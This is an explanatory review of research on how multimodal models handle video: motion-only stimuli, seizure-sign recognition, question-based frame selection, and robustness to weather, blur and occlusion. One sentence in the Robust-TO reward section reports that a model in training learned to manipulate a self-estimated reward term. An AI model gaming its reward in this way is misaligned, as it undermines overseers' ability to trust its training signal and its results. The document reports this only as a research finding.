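*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can use movement. Each of its 451 videos hides a word, an object or a scene in black and white specks. For words and objects, the specks inside the hidden shape move in the opposite direction to those outside it. People can see the shape while the video plays, but any single frame looks like random noise.

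Six people identified about 98% of the hidden words, objects and scenes. Every model tested scored 0%, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training two of the open models on 400 of the videos did not help.

The researchers also varied the frame rate. Three people watched 120 of the videos and identified none at one frame per second, 12.8% at five, 59.4% at ten and 95.0% at twenty. Higher rates restored the evidence that low rates had removed, but four models stayed at 0% at every rate up to 30.

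In another test, standard software calculated the movement between frames and outlined it on the pictures. GPT-4o then scored 59.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B 51.5%, so both could often recognise the hidden content once it was outlined. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models' design prevents them from extracting movement that is visible only across frames.

Image resizing could also explain the 0% scores. The specks are only one to three pixels wide, so if a model's software shrinks each frame before encoding it, the specks could blur together and the movement could disappear, even at 30 frames per second. Newer models may also do better. A single frame of ordinary footage usually contains a good deal of information, so the 0% scores can't be used to estimate how often models fail on real events.

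### Recognising the signs of a seizure

Brief movements also matter in medicine, where doctors use the visible signs of a seizure to help decide whether it is epileptic and where in the brain it began. Some signs, such as a stiffened arm, last many seconds, while others are as brief as a blink. In *Seizure-Semiology-Suite (S3)*, Zhang, Monsoor and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models on 438 recordings of 116 adults at a hospital in Los Angeles. Epilepsy specialists, and annotators they had trained, labelled 20 signs in each recording.

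In the main test of whether a sign was present, the software split each recording into overlapping windows of 30 or 60 seconds and gave the model two frames per second. It counted a sign as present if the model reported it in any window. The researchers then raised the frame rate for four of the signs, apparently using Qwen3-VL-32B, since its scores in the main test match those reported here at two frames per second. In a separate comparison, clinicians also judged the recordings at two frames per second.

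The table shows F1 scores out of 100 on recordings from patients who were not in the training data.

| Sign | One model, 2 frames per second | Same model, 4 | Same model, 10 | Best model, 2 | Clinicians, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffening (tonic) | 55 | 61 | 62 | 69 | 87 |
| Rhythmic jerking (clonic) | 53 | 64 | 66 | 59 | 84 |
| Rapid blinking | 8 | 15 | 19 | 43 | 52 |
| Face twitching | 33 | 33 | 34 | 44 | 83 |

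Rapid blinking seems hard to recognize mainly because the frames miss it. With frames half a second apart, many blinks fall entirely between them, and even the clinicians scored only 52. More frames helped the model, but it still scored only 19 at ten frames per second.

For face twitching, the model failed to use evidence that was in the frames. Clinicians scored 83 from two frames per second, so the frames contained most of what they needed, yet raising the rate to ten improved the model's score by only one point. Even that score overstates the model's ability, because at two frames per second Qwen3-VL-32B reported twitching in every recording that had it and in nearly all those that didn't. Qwen3-Omni-30B, the best model on this sign, appears to have answered yes every time. Combining the windows makes such false alarms more likely, because a wrong yes in any one window counts as a yes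 for the whole recording.

Both problems seem to affect the recognition of jerking. Raising the frame rate from two to ten frames per second improved the model's score by 13 points, but the model still scored 18 points lower than the clinicians, who saw a fifth as many frames.

Because the clinicians are specialists, the comparison does not show whether the models' errors come from poor visual perception or a lack of medical knowledge. A model might detect a small movement of the cheek without identifying it as a twitch. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on seizure recordings raised its average F1 score across the signs from 38 to 47, which suggests that unfamiliarity was part of the problem. But the fine-tuned model could not tell left from right, and answered "left" whenever it had to say which way a patient's head turned. The researchers had only 98 training examples for that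 question.

Sparse sampling also made it harder to identify when a sign began. Given a 60-second clip centred on the start of the jerking, Qwen3-VL-8B was off by 23.7 seconds on average. This is already poor, since always choosing the start of the clip would give an error of 30 seconds. With 60 frames spread over the whole recording, the average error rose to 35.0 seconds. Part of the increase may be due to the longer recordings, which leave more room for error.

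On one task, identifying epileptic seizures, the best system scored 96, while the clinicians scored 91 from two frames per second. However, most of the seizures were epileptic, so calling every one epileptic would score about 81. In the best system, the fine-tuned language model answered yes or no for each of the 20 signs, and a separate statistical classifier, trained on labelled cases, made the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues found that this classifier relied most on head turning and stiffening, signs that usually last long enough to appear in several frames.

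## Choosing frames to fit the question

Frame selection keeps the number of frames fixed and changes which ones the model sees. If the question mentions a burner, the software looks for frames that show one. Most of the experiments below vary only the choice of frames and keep the answering model and the questions the same.

### Relevance and coverage

The simplest method, called top-K, scores every candidate frame against the question and keeps the K highest. The scores come from a model trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP. One part of CLIP turns the frame into a list of numbers, g, and another turns the question into a list of the same length, q. The relevance score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

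r = (g · q) / (|g| |q|)

The closer r is to 1, the better the frame matches the wording of the question.

Suppose someone asks how many times the teacher lights the burner in the 20-minute chemistry lesson. The teacher lights it twice, at different benches. The budget is three frames, and the six candidates have these invented scores:

| Frame | Time | What it shows | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
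| A | 3:02 | First lighting | 0.90 |
| B | 3:03 | First lighting | 0.88 |
| C | 3:04 | First lighting | 0.86 |
| D | 9:30 | Teacher writing on the board | 0.30 |
| E | 16:10 | Second lighting | 0.82 |
| F | 18:00 | Pupils packing up | 0.20 |

Top-K keeps A, B and C, and a model given only these will probably answer "once". Because neighbouring frames look alike, they get similar scores, so one high-scoring moment can use up the whole budget.

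The usual remedy is to subtract something for similarity to the frames already chosen. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Anchored Frame Selection for Effective Long-Video Understanding*, describe a standard rule of this kind, maximal marginal relevance. The software picks one frame at a time, always taking the one with the highest value of:

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar chosen frame

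Suppose A, B and C have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, every other pair has 0.50, and λ is 0.5. The software takes A first. B then scores 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.035, while E scores 0.5 × 0.82 − 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.16, so the software takes E second and B third. The model now receives both lightings. Too strong a penalty also wastes frames. At λ = 0.2, the third choice would be D, which is unlike the others but useless for this question.

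### MarKey: what each frame adds

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MarKey*, add an explicit reward for covering the rest of the video. Their method also picks one frame at a time, and values each remaining frame i as follows:

uᵢ = 0.7rᵢ + 0.2κᵢ − 0.1ρᵢ

Here r is relevance, ρ is the similarity to the most similar chosen frame, and κ is the coverage gain. To calculate κ, the software first picks up to 648 reference frames, or anchors, from across the video. For each anchor a, it records mₐ, the anchor's similarity to the closest frame chosen so far (zero at the start). If sₐᵢ is the anchor's similarity to candidate i, and there are M anchors, then:

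κᵢ = (1/M) Σₐ max(sₐᵢ − mₐ, 0)

A candidate therefore earns credit only for anchors that it resembles more closely than any chosen frame does.

With the six burner frames as both candidates and anchors, MarKey also takes A first. B would then add almost no coverage (κ = 0.008), and E would add more (κ = 0.083). The totals are 0.523 for B and 0.541 for E, so MarKey takes E next. Relevance has most of the weight in these totals, and MarKey would have taken B if E's relevance had been below 0.79.

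Shi and colleagues tested each part of the formula by giving Qwen3-VL-8B 32 frames per video and changing only the rule that chose them.

| Rule | LongVideoBench | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 60.4% | 64.3% |
| Relevance only (top-K) | 62.2% | 64.4% |
| Coverage and redundancy, no relevance | 61.0% | 64.8% |
| Relevance and coverage | 64.2% | 65.4% |
| Relevance and redundancy | 64.0% | 66.1% |
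| All three | 65.7% | 68.1% |

Choosing frames by relevance alone made almost no difference on Video-MME, and neither did choosing them by coverage and redundancy without relevance. When asked how many national flags appear in one video, the model answered three with frames from AKS, an earlier selection method, and four, the correct answer, with frames from MarKey.

The paper compares seven sets of weights on these same two benchmarks, and the set used for the main results scored highest on both, so the results may slightly overstate the method's benefit. But every set beat uniform sampling, by at least 3.5 points on LongVideoBench and at least 2.4 points on Video-MME.

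### FOCUS: finding the right stretch without scoring every frame

Scoring every frame takes a lot of computation, because an hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames. Many selection methods therefore sample the video at one frame per second first, which can miss a half-second event before selection begins.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FOCUS*, avoid this by scoring a small sample from the full video. They found that the relevance scores of frames up to about five seconds apart are usually well correlated, so a few scores can represent a short stretch. They treat the choice of where to look as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. Each 16-second clip is a machine, and scoring one random frame from it is a pull of the lever. The method has four steps:

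1. Score a few random frames from every clip. Calculate each clip's average score, μ, and a margin of uncertainty, β.
2. Rank the clips by μ + β, and score more frames from roughly the top quarter.
3. Rank the clips again by their plain averages, and keep the best.
4. Divide the frame budget equally among these clips. Give each unscored frame the score of its nearest scored neighbour, then draw frames at random, favouring high scores.

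The margin of uncertainty is:

β = √(2σ² ln n / N) + 3 ln n / N

Here σ² is the variance of the scores in the clip, N is the number of frames scored in it, and n is the number scored in the whole video. In the first step N is the same for every clip, so the last term doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking then depends only on the average score plus a bonus for varied scores.

For instance, if the software scores four frames in each of the chemistry lesson's 75 clips, the bonus is about 1.7 times the standard deviation. A clip with an average score of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20 then ranks above one with an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, because it may contain one very relevant frame among several less relevant ones.

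Zhu and colleagues prove that a slower version, which scores frames one at a time until the ranking settles, will very probably find the clips with the highest average relevance. The version they tested stops after two rounds, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The proof also doesn't show that the most relevant clips contain the answer.

FOCUS scored 1.6% of the frames in LongVideoBench and took 5.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor. AKS, which balances the frames' relevance against their spread over time, took 9.3 hours at one frame per second. The researchers estimate that scoring every frame would take 255 hours.

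Frame selection still struggles with brief events. Four random frames from a 16-second clip have a 23% chance of including a one-second event. In one of the failures Zhu and colleagues describe, FOCUS missed the crucial segment, which lasted one or two seconds in a ten-minute video.

### Gains by video length

Both papers report accuracy on LongVideoBench for short videos (under 3 minutes), medium ones (3 to 20 minutes) and long ones (over 20 minutes). Zhu and colleagues used LLaVA-Video-7B with 64 frames, and Shi and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B with 32.

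| Rule | LLaVA-Video: short | Medium | Long | Qwen3-VL: short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 67.5% | 57.4% | 51.8% | 74.8% | 59.5% | 51.8% |
| Top-K | 72.3% | 58.0% | 60.5% | – | – | – |
| AKS | 72.3% | 59.2% | 56.1% | 74.0% | 60.4% | 53.6% |
| FOCUS | 72.3% | 59.0% | 63.7% | 70.4% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| MarKey | – | – | – | 74.1% | 65.8% | 59.6% |

On long videos, FOCUS gained 11.9 points over uniform sampling in its developers' test. Selecting frames by relevance alone (top-K) accounted for most of that, with a gain of 8.7. (The paper's text reports that FOCUS beat top-K by 7.6 points, but that is its lead over AKS. It beat top-K by 3.2.) In the test by Shi and colleagues, FOCUS gained 5.7 points on long videos and lost 4.4 on short ones. MarKey gained 7.8 points on long videos and 6.3 on medium ones, and lost 0.7 on short ones. With 32 frames, uniform sampling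 already takes a frame at least every six seconds from a three-minute video, so choosing frames selectively helps less and can still discard useful ones.

The benefit also depends on the questions. On Video-MME, FOCUS gained only 1.8 points on long videos with LLaVA-Video, and top-K did worse than uniform sampling at every video length. Zhu and colleagues point out that LongVideoBench questions tend to be about a particular scene, whereas Video-MME questions are more about the video as a whole. When Shi and colleagues tested FOCUS on Video-MME, it scored 1.2 points below uniform sampling.

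Frame selection tends to matter most when the model is given few frames. Chen and colleagues' method splits a video into visually similar stretches, takes the most relevant frame from each, and then adds other relevant frames that differ from those already chosen. On Video-MME, it raised the accuracy of LLaVA-Video-7B by 4.7 points with eight frames and by 1.0 with 64. MarKey is an exception, with a gain of 4.2 points on LongVideoBench even at 128 frames.

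In each of these papers, the researchers' own method came first overall in the main comparison on Video-MME and LongVideoBench. Independent evidence is therefore valuable, and a later section describes a full-scale retest of several selection rules.

### KFS-Bench: scoring the frames as well as the answers

Accuracy is an indirect measure of frame selection, because a model can guess correctly without the right frames or answer wrongly with them. In *KFS-Bench* (Li, Ishida and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the scenes needed to answer 1,291 questions from LongVideoBench and 888 from Video-MME. Of these, 604 need more than one scene. If two separate segments supply the same information, they count as one scene, and a frame from either is enough.

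The benchmark uses two basic measures:

Key frame rate = chosen frames inside a marked scene / all chosen frames

Scene hit rate = marked scenes with at least one chosen frame / all marked scenes

In the burner example, frames A, B and C have a key frame rate of 100% but a scene hit rate of 50%. Replacing C with E raises the scene hit rate to 100%.

Li and colleagues then used the annotations to build sets of frames with known rates and gave them to InternVL3-8B. In the rows marked "few scenes", they aimed for a scene hit rate of 20% but always included at least one scene.

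| Frames supplied | Video-MME | LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None from marked scenes | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| 20% from marked scenes, few scenes | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| 20% from marked scenes, all scenes | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| 100% from marked scenes, few scenes | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| 100% from marked scenes, all scenes | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Covering every scene added 2.3 points when a fifth of the frames were relevant and about 6 points when all of them were. Even then, the model got more than a fifth of the questions wrong.

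How the frames were divided between scenes also mattered. Even when every frame was relevant and every scene had at least one, a very uneven division lowered accuracy on Video-MME from about 73% to 68%. Dividing the frames equally worked about as well as dividing them in proportion to scene length.

The researchers combine these findings into one score. For each question, they take the cube root of the product of three numbers:

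(key frame rate × balanced scene recall × distribution similarity)^(1/3)

Balanced scene recall is like the scene hit rate, but a scene counts only if it has a fair share of the relevant frames. A fair share is either an equal share or one proportional to the scene's length, whichever is smaller, with a minimum of one frame. Distribution similarity is the cosine similarity between the actual division of frames among scenes and the closest division on the range from equal to proportional. The overall score is the geometric mean across questions, with a floor of 0.01 so that one complete miss doesn't reduce it to zero.

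This score's rank correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.89, depending on the dataset and models. Each figure comes from 400 runs, but all the runs used one of two selection methods with different settings. The evidence is therefore stronger for using the score to tune those methods than for using it to rank new ones.

With 64 frames on LongVideoBench, uniform sampling scored 0.14 out of 1, AKS 0.24, and the researchers' own method, ASCS, 0.27, so even the best of the three was far from ideal. ASCS groups frames that look alike and draws from every group, but gives more weight to relevance when the relevance scores have sharp peaks. It is designed this way because some questions, such as "Which of the following scene sequences is correct?", name nothing to look for. Li and colleagues report that relevance-based methods often do worse than uniform sampling on such questions.

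On LongVideoBench, ASCS helped less when the answer depended on several scenes. Across four combinations of model and frame budget, it raised accuracy by 5.1 to 8.2 points for questions that needed one scene and by 1.2 to 2.7 points for those that needed more. The pattern on Video-MME was mixed.

### Four small models under the same rules

Developers often test their models with different frame-sampling rules, which makes the reported scores hard to compare. In *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter*, Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of choosing up to 96 frames from a video, and gave four small models the same frames under each method. Uniform sampling took two frames per second. MaxInfo started with 1,000 evenly spaced frames and picked ones that differed from each other. CSTA, a network trained to summarise videos, picked the frames it rated most important.

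MaxInfo and CSTA choose frames without using the question, so this experiment tests selection by variety and general importance, not relevance. The table shows accuracy on Video-MME and on MVBench, whose clips average 16 seconds.

| Model | Video-MME: uniform | MaxInfo | CSTA | MVBench: uniform | MaxInfo | CSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 60.9% | 57.5% | 57.9% | 64.3% | 68.4% | 64.0% |
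| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 50.7% | 48.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% | 51.0% | 50.5% |
| InternVL3-2B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.3% | 65.1% | 63.1% | 65.8% |
| Ovis2-2B | 54.2% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 65.8% | 62.8% | 62.3% |

All four models did best with uniform sampling on Video-MME. For three of them, its lead over the next-best method was smaller than the reported standard error of 1.66 points, so the consistency across models is better evidence for uniform sampling than the size of any one lead. On MVBench, Qwen2.5-VL did best with MaxInfo and InternVL3 did best with CSTA, though CSTA's lead was only 0.7 points, less than the standard error of 0.76.

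Qwen2.5-VL's gain of 4.1 points may come from receiving more frames rather than from better selection. Sampling at two frames per second yields 32 frames from a 16-second clip, whereas MaxInfo could supply up to 96, so on short clips the model may have received more frames as well as different ones.

Selecting frames made the runs about three to six times as long. Video-MME took 5.2 to 6.9 hours with uniform sampling and 21.3 to 23.5 hours with selection, mostly because the software had to process the initial pool of frames. Chen and colleagues report that preparation also took most of the time in their question-based method. Preparing a video took 51 seconds on average, while the model needed three seconds to answer from the 16 chosen frames.

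Using the same sampling rule for every model also changed their ranking. In their developers' reports, InternVL3 scored 70.0% on MVBench with 16 evenly spaced frames, Qwen2.5-VL scored 67.0% with two frames per second (up to 768 frames), and Ovis2 scored 64.9% with at most 12 frames. When Brkic and colleagues gave all three models two frames per second, Ovis2 moved from last to first, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 5.1 points to 1.5, which is too small to name a winner. With frames chosen by MaxInfo, Qwen2.5-VL led by 5.3 points, so even a fair comparison applies only to the sampling rule it used.

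### CRAFT: selection alongside a transcript

When a transcript already supplies much of the answer, choosing better frames may matter less. In *CRAFT*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) tested frame selection in a system that writes short reports from several news videos and cites a video for each statement. A model that takes pictures and text, but not sound, lists factual claims based on the question and on frames and an ASR transcript from each video. Other models check the claims, and a text-only language model combines them into a report.

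The selector scores frames with CLIP and balances relevance against spread over time, much as AKS does. To test it under a tighter limit, the researchers cut the frame budget from 128 per video to 64 on the MAGMaR benchmark and to 32 on the WikiVideo benchmark. Precision is the share of the system's statements that a reference report supports, and recall is the share of the reference's facts that the system's report includes. The average also includes citation accuracy.

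| Frames | MAGMaR: precision | Recall | Average | WikiVideo: precision | Recall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128, uniform | 76.0 | 81.0 | 73.9 | 87.1 | 84.9 | 82.3 |
| Fewer, uniform | 77.5 | 77.5 | 72.3 | 93.0 | 64.0 | 80.5 |
| Fewer, selected | 82.2 | 74.3 | 71.5 | 94.0 | 83.2 | 82.4 |

On MAGMaR, selection made the reports more precise but less complete, and the average fell by 0.8 points. MAGMaR has only 19 questions, so a difference that small could be chance. Adding the transcript had a much larger effect, raising the average from 67.3 to 73.9. Halving the number of uniformly sampled frames lowered the average by only 1.6 points.

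Selection looks much better on WikiVideo, where it raised recall by 19.2 points. But recall with uniform sampling was oddly low. The videos last about a minute on average, so 32 frames still means one every two seconds, and the transcripts should have supplied the speech. Recall with uniform sampling was also close to the 62.0 that the system scored before the researchers added transcripts, so something other than missed frames may have contributed to the low score.

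CRAFT also discards transcripts that look like ASR loops, such as those in which the same token occurs eight times in a row. This would remove some of Whisper's hallucinations, but it would miss a fluent invented sentence that occurs only once. Bhosale and colleagues did not vary transcript quality, so their experiment doesn't show whether better frames can make up for a bad transcript.

### When the scoring model meets unfamiliar footage

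Question-based selection relies on a second model to score the frames, and domain shift can affect that model too. Suppose a surgeon asks when an instrument first touches the cystic duct. If CLIP's training included few endoscopic views, it may give nearly every frame the same score, which makes the selection close to random. It may also give high scores to frames that show the instrument clearly but at the wrong moment. The selector would then pick frames from the wrong part of the operation, while uniform sampling would at least cover all of it. Fog or blur could distort the scores in the same way.

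Chen and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the scoring models' training can affect which frames their method chooses, and that settings tuned on one kind of video may not suit another. They did not measure either effect.

Some evidence suggests that frame selection is sensitive to the scoring model even on standard benchmarks. On LongVideoBench, FOCUS gained 4.6 points over uniform sampling with BLIP as its scoring model, but only 1.3 with CLIP. Shi and colleagues found the reverse for MarKey, which did best with a version of CLIP and gained relatively little with BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP. Developers therefore can't assume that the scoring model that did best in someone else's system will do best in theirs.

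One of the methods that Li and colleagues tested has an exponent that controls how strongly it favours relevant frames. They set it to 7 for LongVideoBench and 2 for Video-MME. Choosing the exponent for a new kind of footage would normally require questions with known answers, which a hospital or factory may not have.

First-person video offers a partial test. Zhu and colleagues tried FOCUS on VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms filmed by someone walking through them. FOCUS raised scores by 2.5 points with Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.7 with LLaVA-Video-7B, compared with 7.3 and 4.5 on MLVU, a varied collection of long videos. The smaller gains do not necessarily mean the scoring model failed, because the VSI-Bench videos are shorter and questions about distance and layout may not depend on a few particular frames.

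Shi and colleagues used EgoLifeQA, which draws on a week of daily life recorded by six people living together. Uniform sampling and top-K both scored 32.7%, AKS 30.7%, FOCUS 33.7% and MarKey 37.6%. These gaps are less reliable than they look because, although the paper reports 3,000 test questions, the scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 101. If there were 101 questions, MarKey answered five more correctly than uniform sampling did, and AKS two fewer.

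None of these experiments separates the effect of the scoring model's unfamiliarity with the footage from the effects of differences in the videos and questions. A direct test would keep the videos, questions and answering model fixed and compare a general scoring model with one trained on the same kind of footage. Annotations like those in KFS-Bench would then show whether the second model found more of the necessary scenes.

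ASCS might limit the harm because it relies more on variety when the relevance scores are flat. That could help when a scoring model gives all endoscopic frames similar scores, but not when it gives a few wrong frames very high scores.

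## ROVA and Robust-TO: frames spoiled by weather, blur and occlusion

A frame from the right moment can still be useless, for example if steam covers the camera lens just as a chemistry teacher lights the burner. Researchers have tried two main remedies. One trains the model on damaged video, and the other measures the damage first so that the model can rely on clearer frames.

### What each kind of damage costs

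*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models on clean and artificially damaged versions of the same videos, with the same questions and no sound. Every model was less accurate on the damaged versions, by 7.8 to 11.4 percentage points overall.

How far scores fell depended more on the type of damage than on the model. Blurred, tinted patches that imitate dirty glass lowered scores by 20.1 points on average, and poor focus lowered them by 14.1. Snow, rain and fog each lowered them by about 9 points, artificial night by 6.4, and overexposure by 5.7. The weather and night effects were applied to driving videos and the others to everyday scenes, so comparisons between the two groups are only rough.

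Scores fell most on basic questions. Dirty glass lowered them by 27.1 points on the simplest questions, such as whether something is present, and by 14.0 on those that combine several observations. The models scored lower on the harder questions to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

### ROVA: training on clean and damaged pairs

*Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026) presents ROVA, a training method that teaches a model to give the same answer, for the same reasons, whether or not the video is damaged.

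The software first makes a damaged copy of each training video, using one of four families of effects:

- weather (fog, rain or snow)
- lighting (dusk, night, overexposure or shadow)
- camera motion (shifting, zooming or rotating)
- occlusion (a still or moving object in the way)

The effects carry over from frame to frame, as real rain would, and their strength varies at random. ROVA also shuffles the frames.

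The model then judges how hard each damaged example is. The software skips examples the model is confident are easy, stores those that are too hard, and trains the model on the rest. It rechecks the stored examples every 50 training steps, in case the model has improved enough to learn from them, and discards any that fail three checks.

The paper describes this judgement in two ways. According to the main text, the model compares its answer on the clean video with its answer on the damaged one. The prompt in the appendix has the model judge only whether the damaged video contains enough information to answer the question. The second test is weaker, because a model that fails to detect what the damage has hidden may answer yes.

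For each example it trains on, the model writes several answers to both versions of the video. ROVA scores each pair of answers as follows:

Reward = F + A + 0.3R + 0.7S

F is 1 if the output has the required format, and A is 1 if the answer is correct. R is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the reasoning on the damaged video matches the reasoning on the clean one, and S is 1 if the two final answers match. GPT-4o scores R and S. Training then uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

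Two wrong answers earn 2 points if both the answers and their reasoning match, the same as a correct answer paired with one that differs completely. A pair that is both consistent and correct earns 3 because of the correctness term.

### How much ROVA helps

The researchers tested ROVA on PVRBench, which adds the same four kinds of damage to drone footage of cities and video of walks through indoor rooms. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

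| Model | Clean: before | Clean: after | Damaged: before | Damaged: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51% | 53% | 33% | 47% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 46% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| Embodied-R-7B | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-13B | 53% | 56% | 40% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57% | 59% | 45% | 56% |

The paper's reported drop of up to 35% on damaged video is relative to the original score. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that is a drop of 18 points, from 51% to 33%. ROVA reduced the gap to 6 points without lowering accuracy on clean video. Occlusion was the most harmful kind of damage for every model in the table, before and after training.

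Some of the improvement may come from extra training on video questions. In a separate comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B started at 43%. Ordinary reinforcement learning without damaged video raised this to 45%, adding pairs of clean and damaged videos raised it to 48%, and choosing examples by difficulty raised it to 53%. By these figures, the choice of examples helped most, but the paper's text gives that step as a rise from 37% to 47%, so the size of each contribution is uncertain.

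He and colleagues also report better reasoning on damaged video, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score rising from 2.55 to 2.99 out of 5. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy scores because GPT-4o graded the reasoning and had also judged consistency during training.

### Why a retriever can choose a ruined frame

ROVA changes the model but not the choice of frames. Ordinary frame selection can worsen the problem on damaged video because its relevance score measures only how well a frame matches the question, not whether the frame is clear enough to use.

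He, Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding*, give an example from a drone flight over a city. The question is in what order the drone passes four landmarks, including a river fountain. In one frame, headlights glare off wet pavement, and the bright streaks look like water. The frame's similarity to the question is 0.71, well above the 0.30 their system requires. A standard model mistook the glare for the fountain and put the landmarks in the wrong order.

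The Robust-TO system estimates how reliable each frame is before the model uses it. Two of its three developers also worked on ROVA.

### Robust-TO's trust scores

Robust-TO calculates three damage scores for every frame, using simple formulas that need no training:

Blur = 1 − min(1, V/500)

Brightness = 2 × |m − 0.5|

Occlusion = 1 − E

V measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, and is low in a blurred frame. m is the average brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). E is the share of pixels on a strong edge, and is often low when an object blocks the view, because the object can leave a large plain area.

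The software rescales each score so that the best frame in the video gets 0 and the worst gets 1. The average of the three is the frame's overall damage, d. It then ranks frames by:

(1 − d) × relevance

Suppose the glare frame has a d of 0.6. Its score would be 0.4 × 0.71 ≈ 0.28. A clear view of the real fountain with a d of 0.1 and a relevance of 0.60 would rank higher, with a score of 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54. Robust-TO would also reject the glare frame, because 1 − d must be at least 0.55.

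Rescaling makes these scores comparable only within one video, so the least foggy frame in a video full of fog can look trustworthy. Averaging can hide a single severe fault, since a frame with the worst possible brightness score and perfect scores for blur and occlusion has a d of only 0.33. The occlusion score measures a lack of edges, so it may penalise a clear view of a blank wall and miss an obstruction such as a parked lorry covered in lettering. He and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't detect when a clear but irrelevant object hides an important one.

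### Three levels of confidence

After selecting frames, Robust-TO splits the question into smaller ones and gives each to a suitable tool, such as an object detector, a text reader or a program that tracks movement. The choice of tool also depends on the type of damage. If the frames are mostly blurred, the model is more likely to use a captioning tool than an object detector, which needs sharp outlines.

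Each tool returns a result and a confidence score, which Robust-TO adjusts for the quality of the frames:

Confidence = tool's own certainty × average reliability of the worst third of its frames

Reliability is 1 − d. Suppose a tool's result has a certainty of 0.90 and is based on nine frames, six with a reliability of 0.95 and three with 0.60. Averaging reliability over all nine frames would give a confidence of 0.75, but averaging over only the worst third gives 0.54. A few poor frames therefore lower the confidence even when most are clear.

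The model sorts the results into three levels:

- High: confidence is at least 0.7 and damage is below 0.3. These results determine the answer.
- Medium: the result is neither high nor low. The model keeps it only if it agrees with the high-confidence results.
- Low: confidence is below 0.3 or damage is at least 0.7. The model uses it only when it has no high-confidence results, and must say that the answer is uncertain.

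In a dashcam example, a standard model working from blurred frames misread the number plate of a car that ran a red light as "B8C-394". Robust-TO used clearer frames and read the correct plate, "B-7742-XK", with a confidence of 0.787. That figure is the text-reading tool's confidence score multiplied by an estimate of image quality, so it does not mean a 79% chance of being right. Other tools measure confidence in different ways.

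### The training reward

Robust-TO also trains its model with GRPO, but on ordinary video without added damage. The reward for one attempt is:

Reward = A + (C + Q + F)/3

A is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and F is 1 if the output has the right format. C is the average, over all tool calls, of the confidence minus half the tool's time penalty. This penalty is based on running time and is 0.30 for captioning and 0.70 for tracking. With a confidence of 0.8, captioning would score 0.65 and tracking 0.45, so the reward favors tracking only when it is likely to give a more reliable result.

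Q discourages the model from splitting a question into too many parts and rewards confident results. A separate, fixed language model estimates how many parts each question needs. When the model being trained made this estimate itself, it learned to manipulate it, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Removing C lowered accuracy by 2.3 points because the model then always chose the tool that used the most resources.

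### What the 56.4% and 54.3% mean

Robust-TO's abstract reports average accuracy of 56.4% on clean video and 54.3% on damaged video. Both figures match the detailed results, but the first averages eight tasks, four from UrbanVideo-Bench (outdoor) and four from VSI-Bench (indoor), while the second averages only the four outdoor tasks. On those four, Robust-TO scored 57.3% with clean video, so damage lowered its accuracy by 3.0 points, not the 2.1 that the abstract seems to imply.

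The five kinds of damage were motion blur, random pixel noise, glare, occlusion and low light. The table shows results on the four outdoor tasks, with the average over all five kinds in the third column.

| System | Clean | Damaged | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 32.2% | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 38.1% | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.9% | 17.5% | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 39.0% | 31.2% | 7.8 |
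| Video-R1 (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 43.0% | 38.7% | 4.3 |
| Robust-TO (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 50.6% | 47.1% | 3.5 |
| Video-R1 (Qwen3-VL-7B) | 52.0% | 48.5% | 3.5 |
| Robust-TO (Qwen3-VL-7B) | 57.3% | 54.3% | 3.0 |

Video-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason about video, is the fairest comparison because it uses the same base models as Robust-TO. With Qwen3-VL, Robust-TO led by 5.8 points on damaged video and by 5.3 on clean video. Most of its advantage therefore comes from answering these questions better in general, perhaps because it uses tools, rather than from coping better with damage.

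The abstract also reports that Robust-TO beat the best open model by 10.6 points on clean video. In that comparison, Robust-TO was built on Qwen3-VL, while the other model was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 45.8%. When both were built on Qwen2.5-VL, the lead was 4.9 points.

Comparing results with and without frame selection gives better evidence for the trust scores. With the Qwen2.5-VL version, selection raised accuracy by 1.6 points on clean video and 3.6 points on damaged video. It also cut the average number of frames from 32 to 20.7 and the time per video from 244 seconds to 158, which is still slow.

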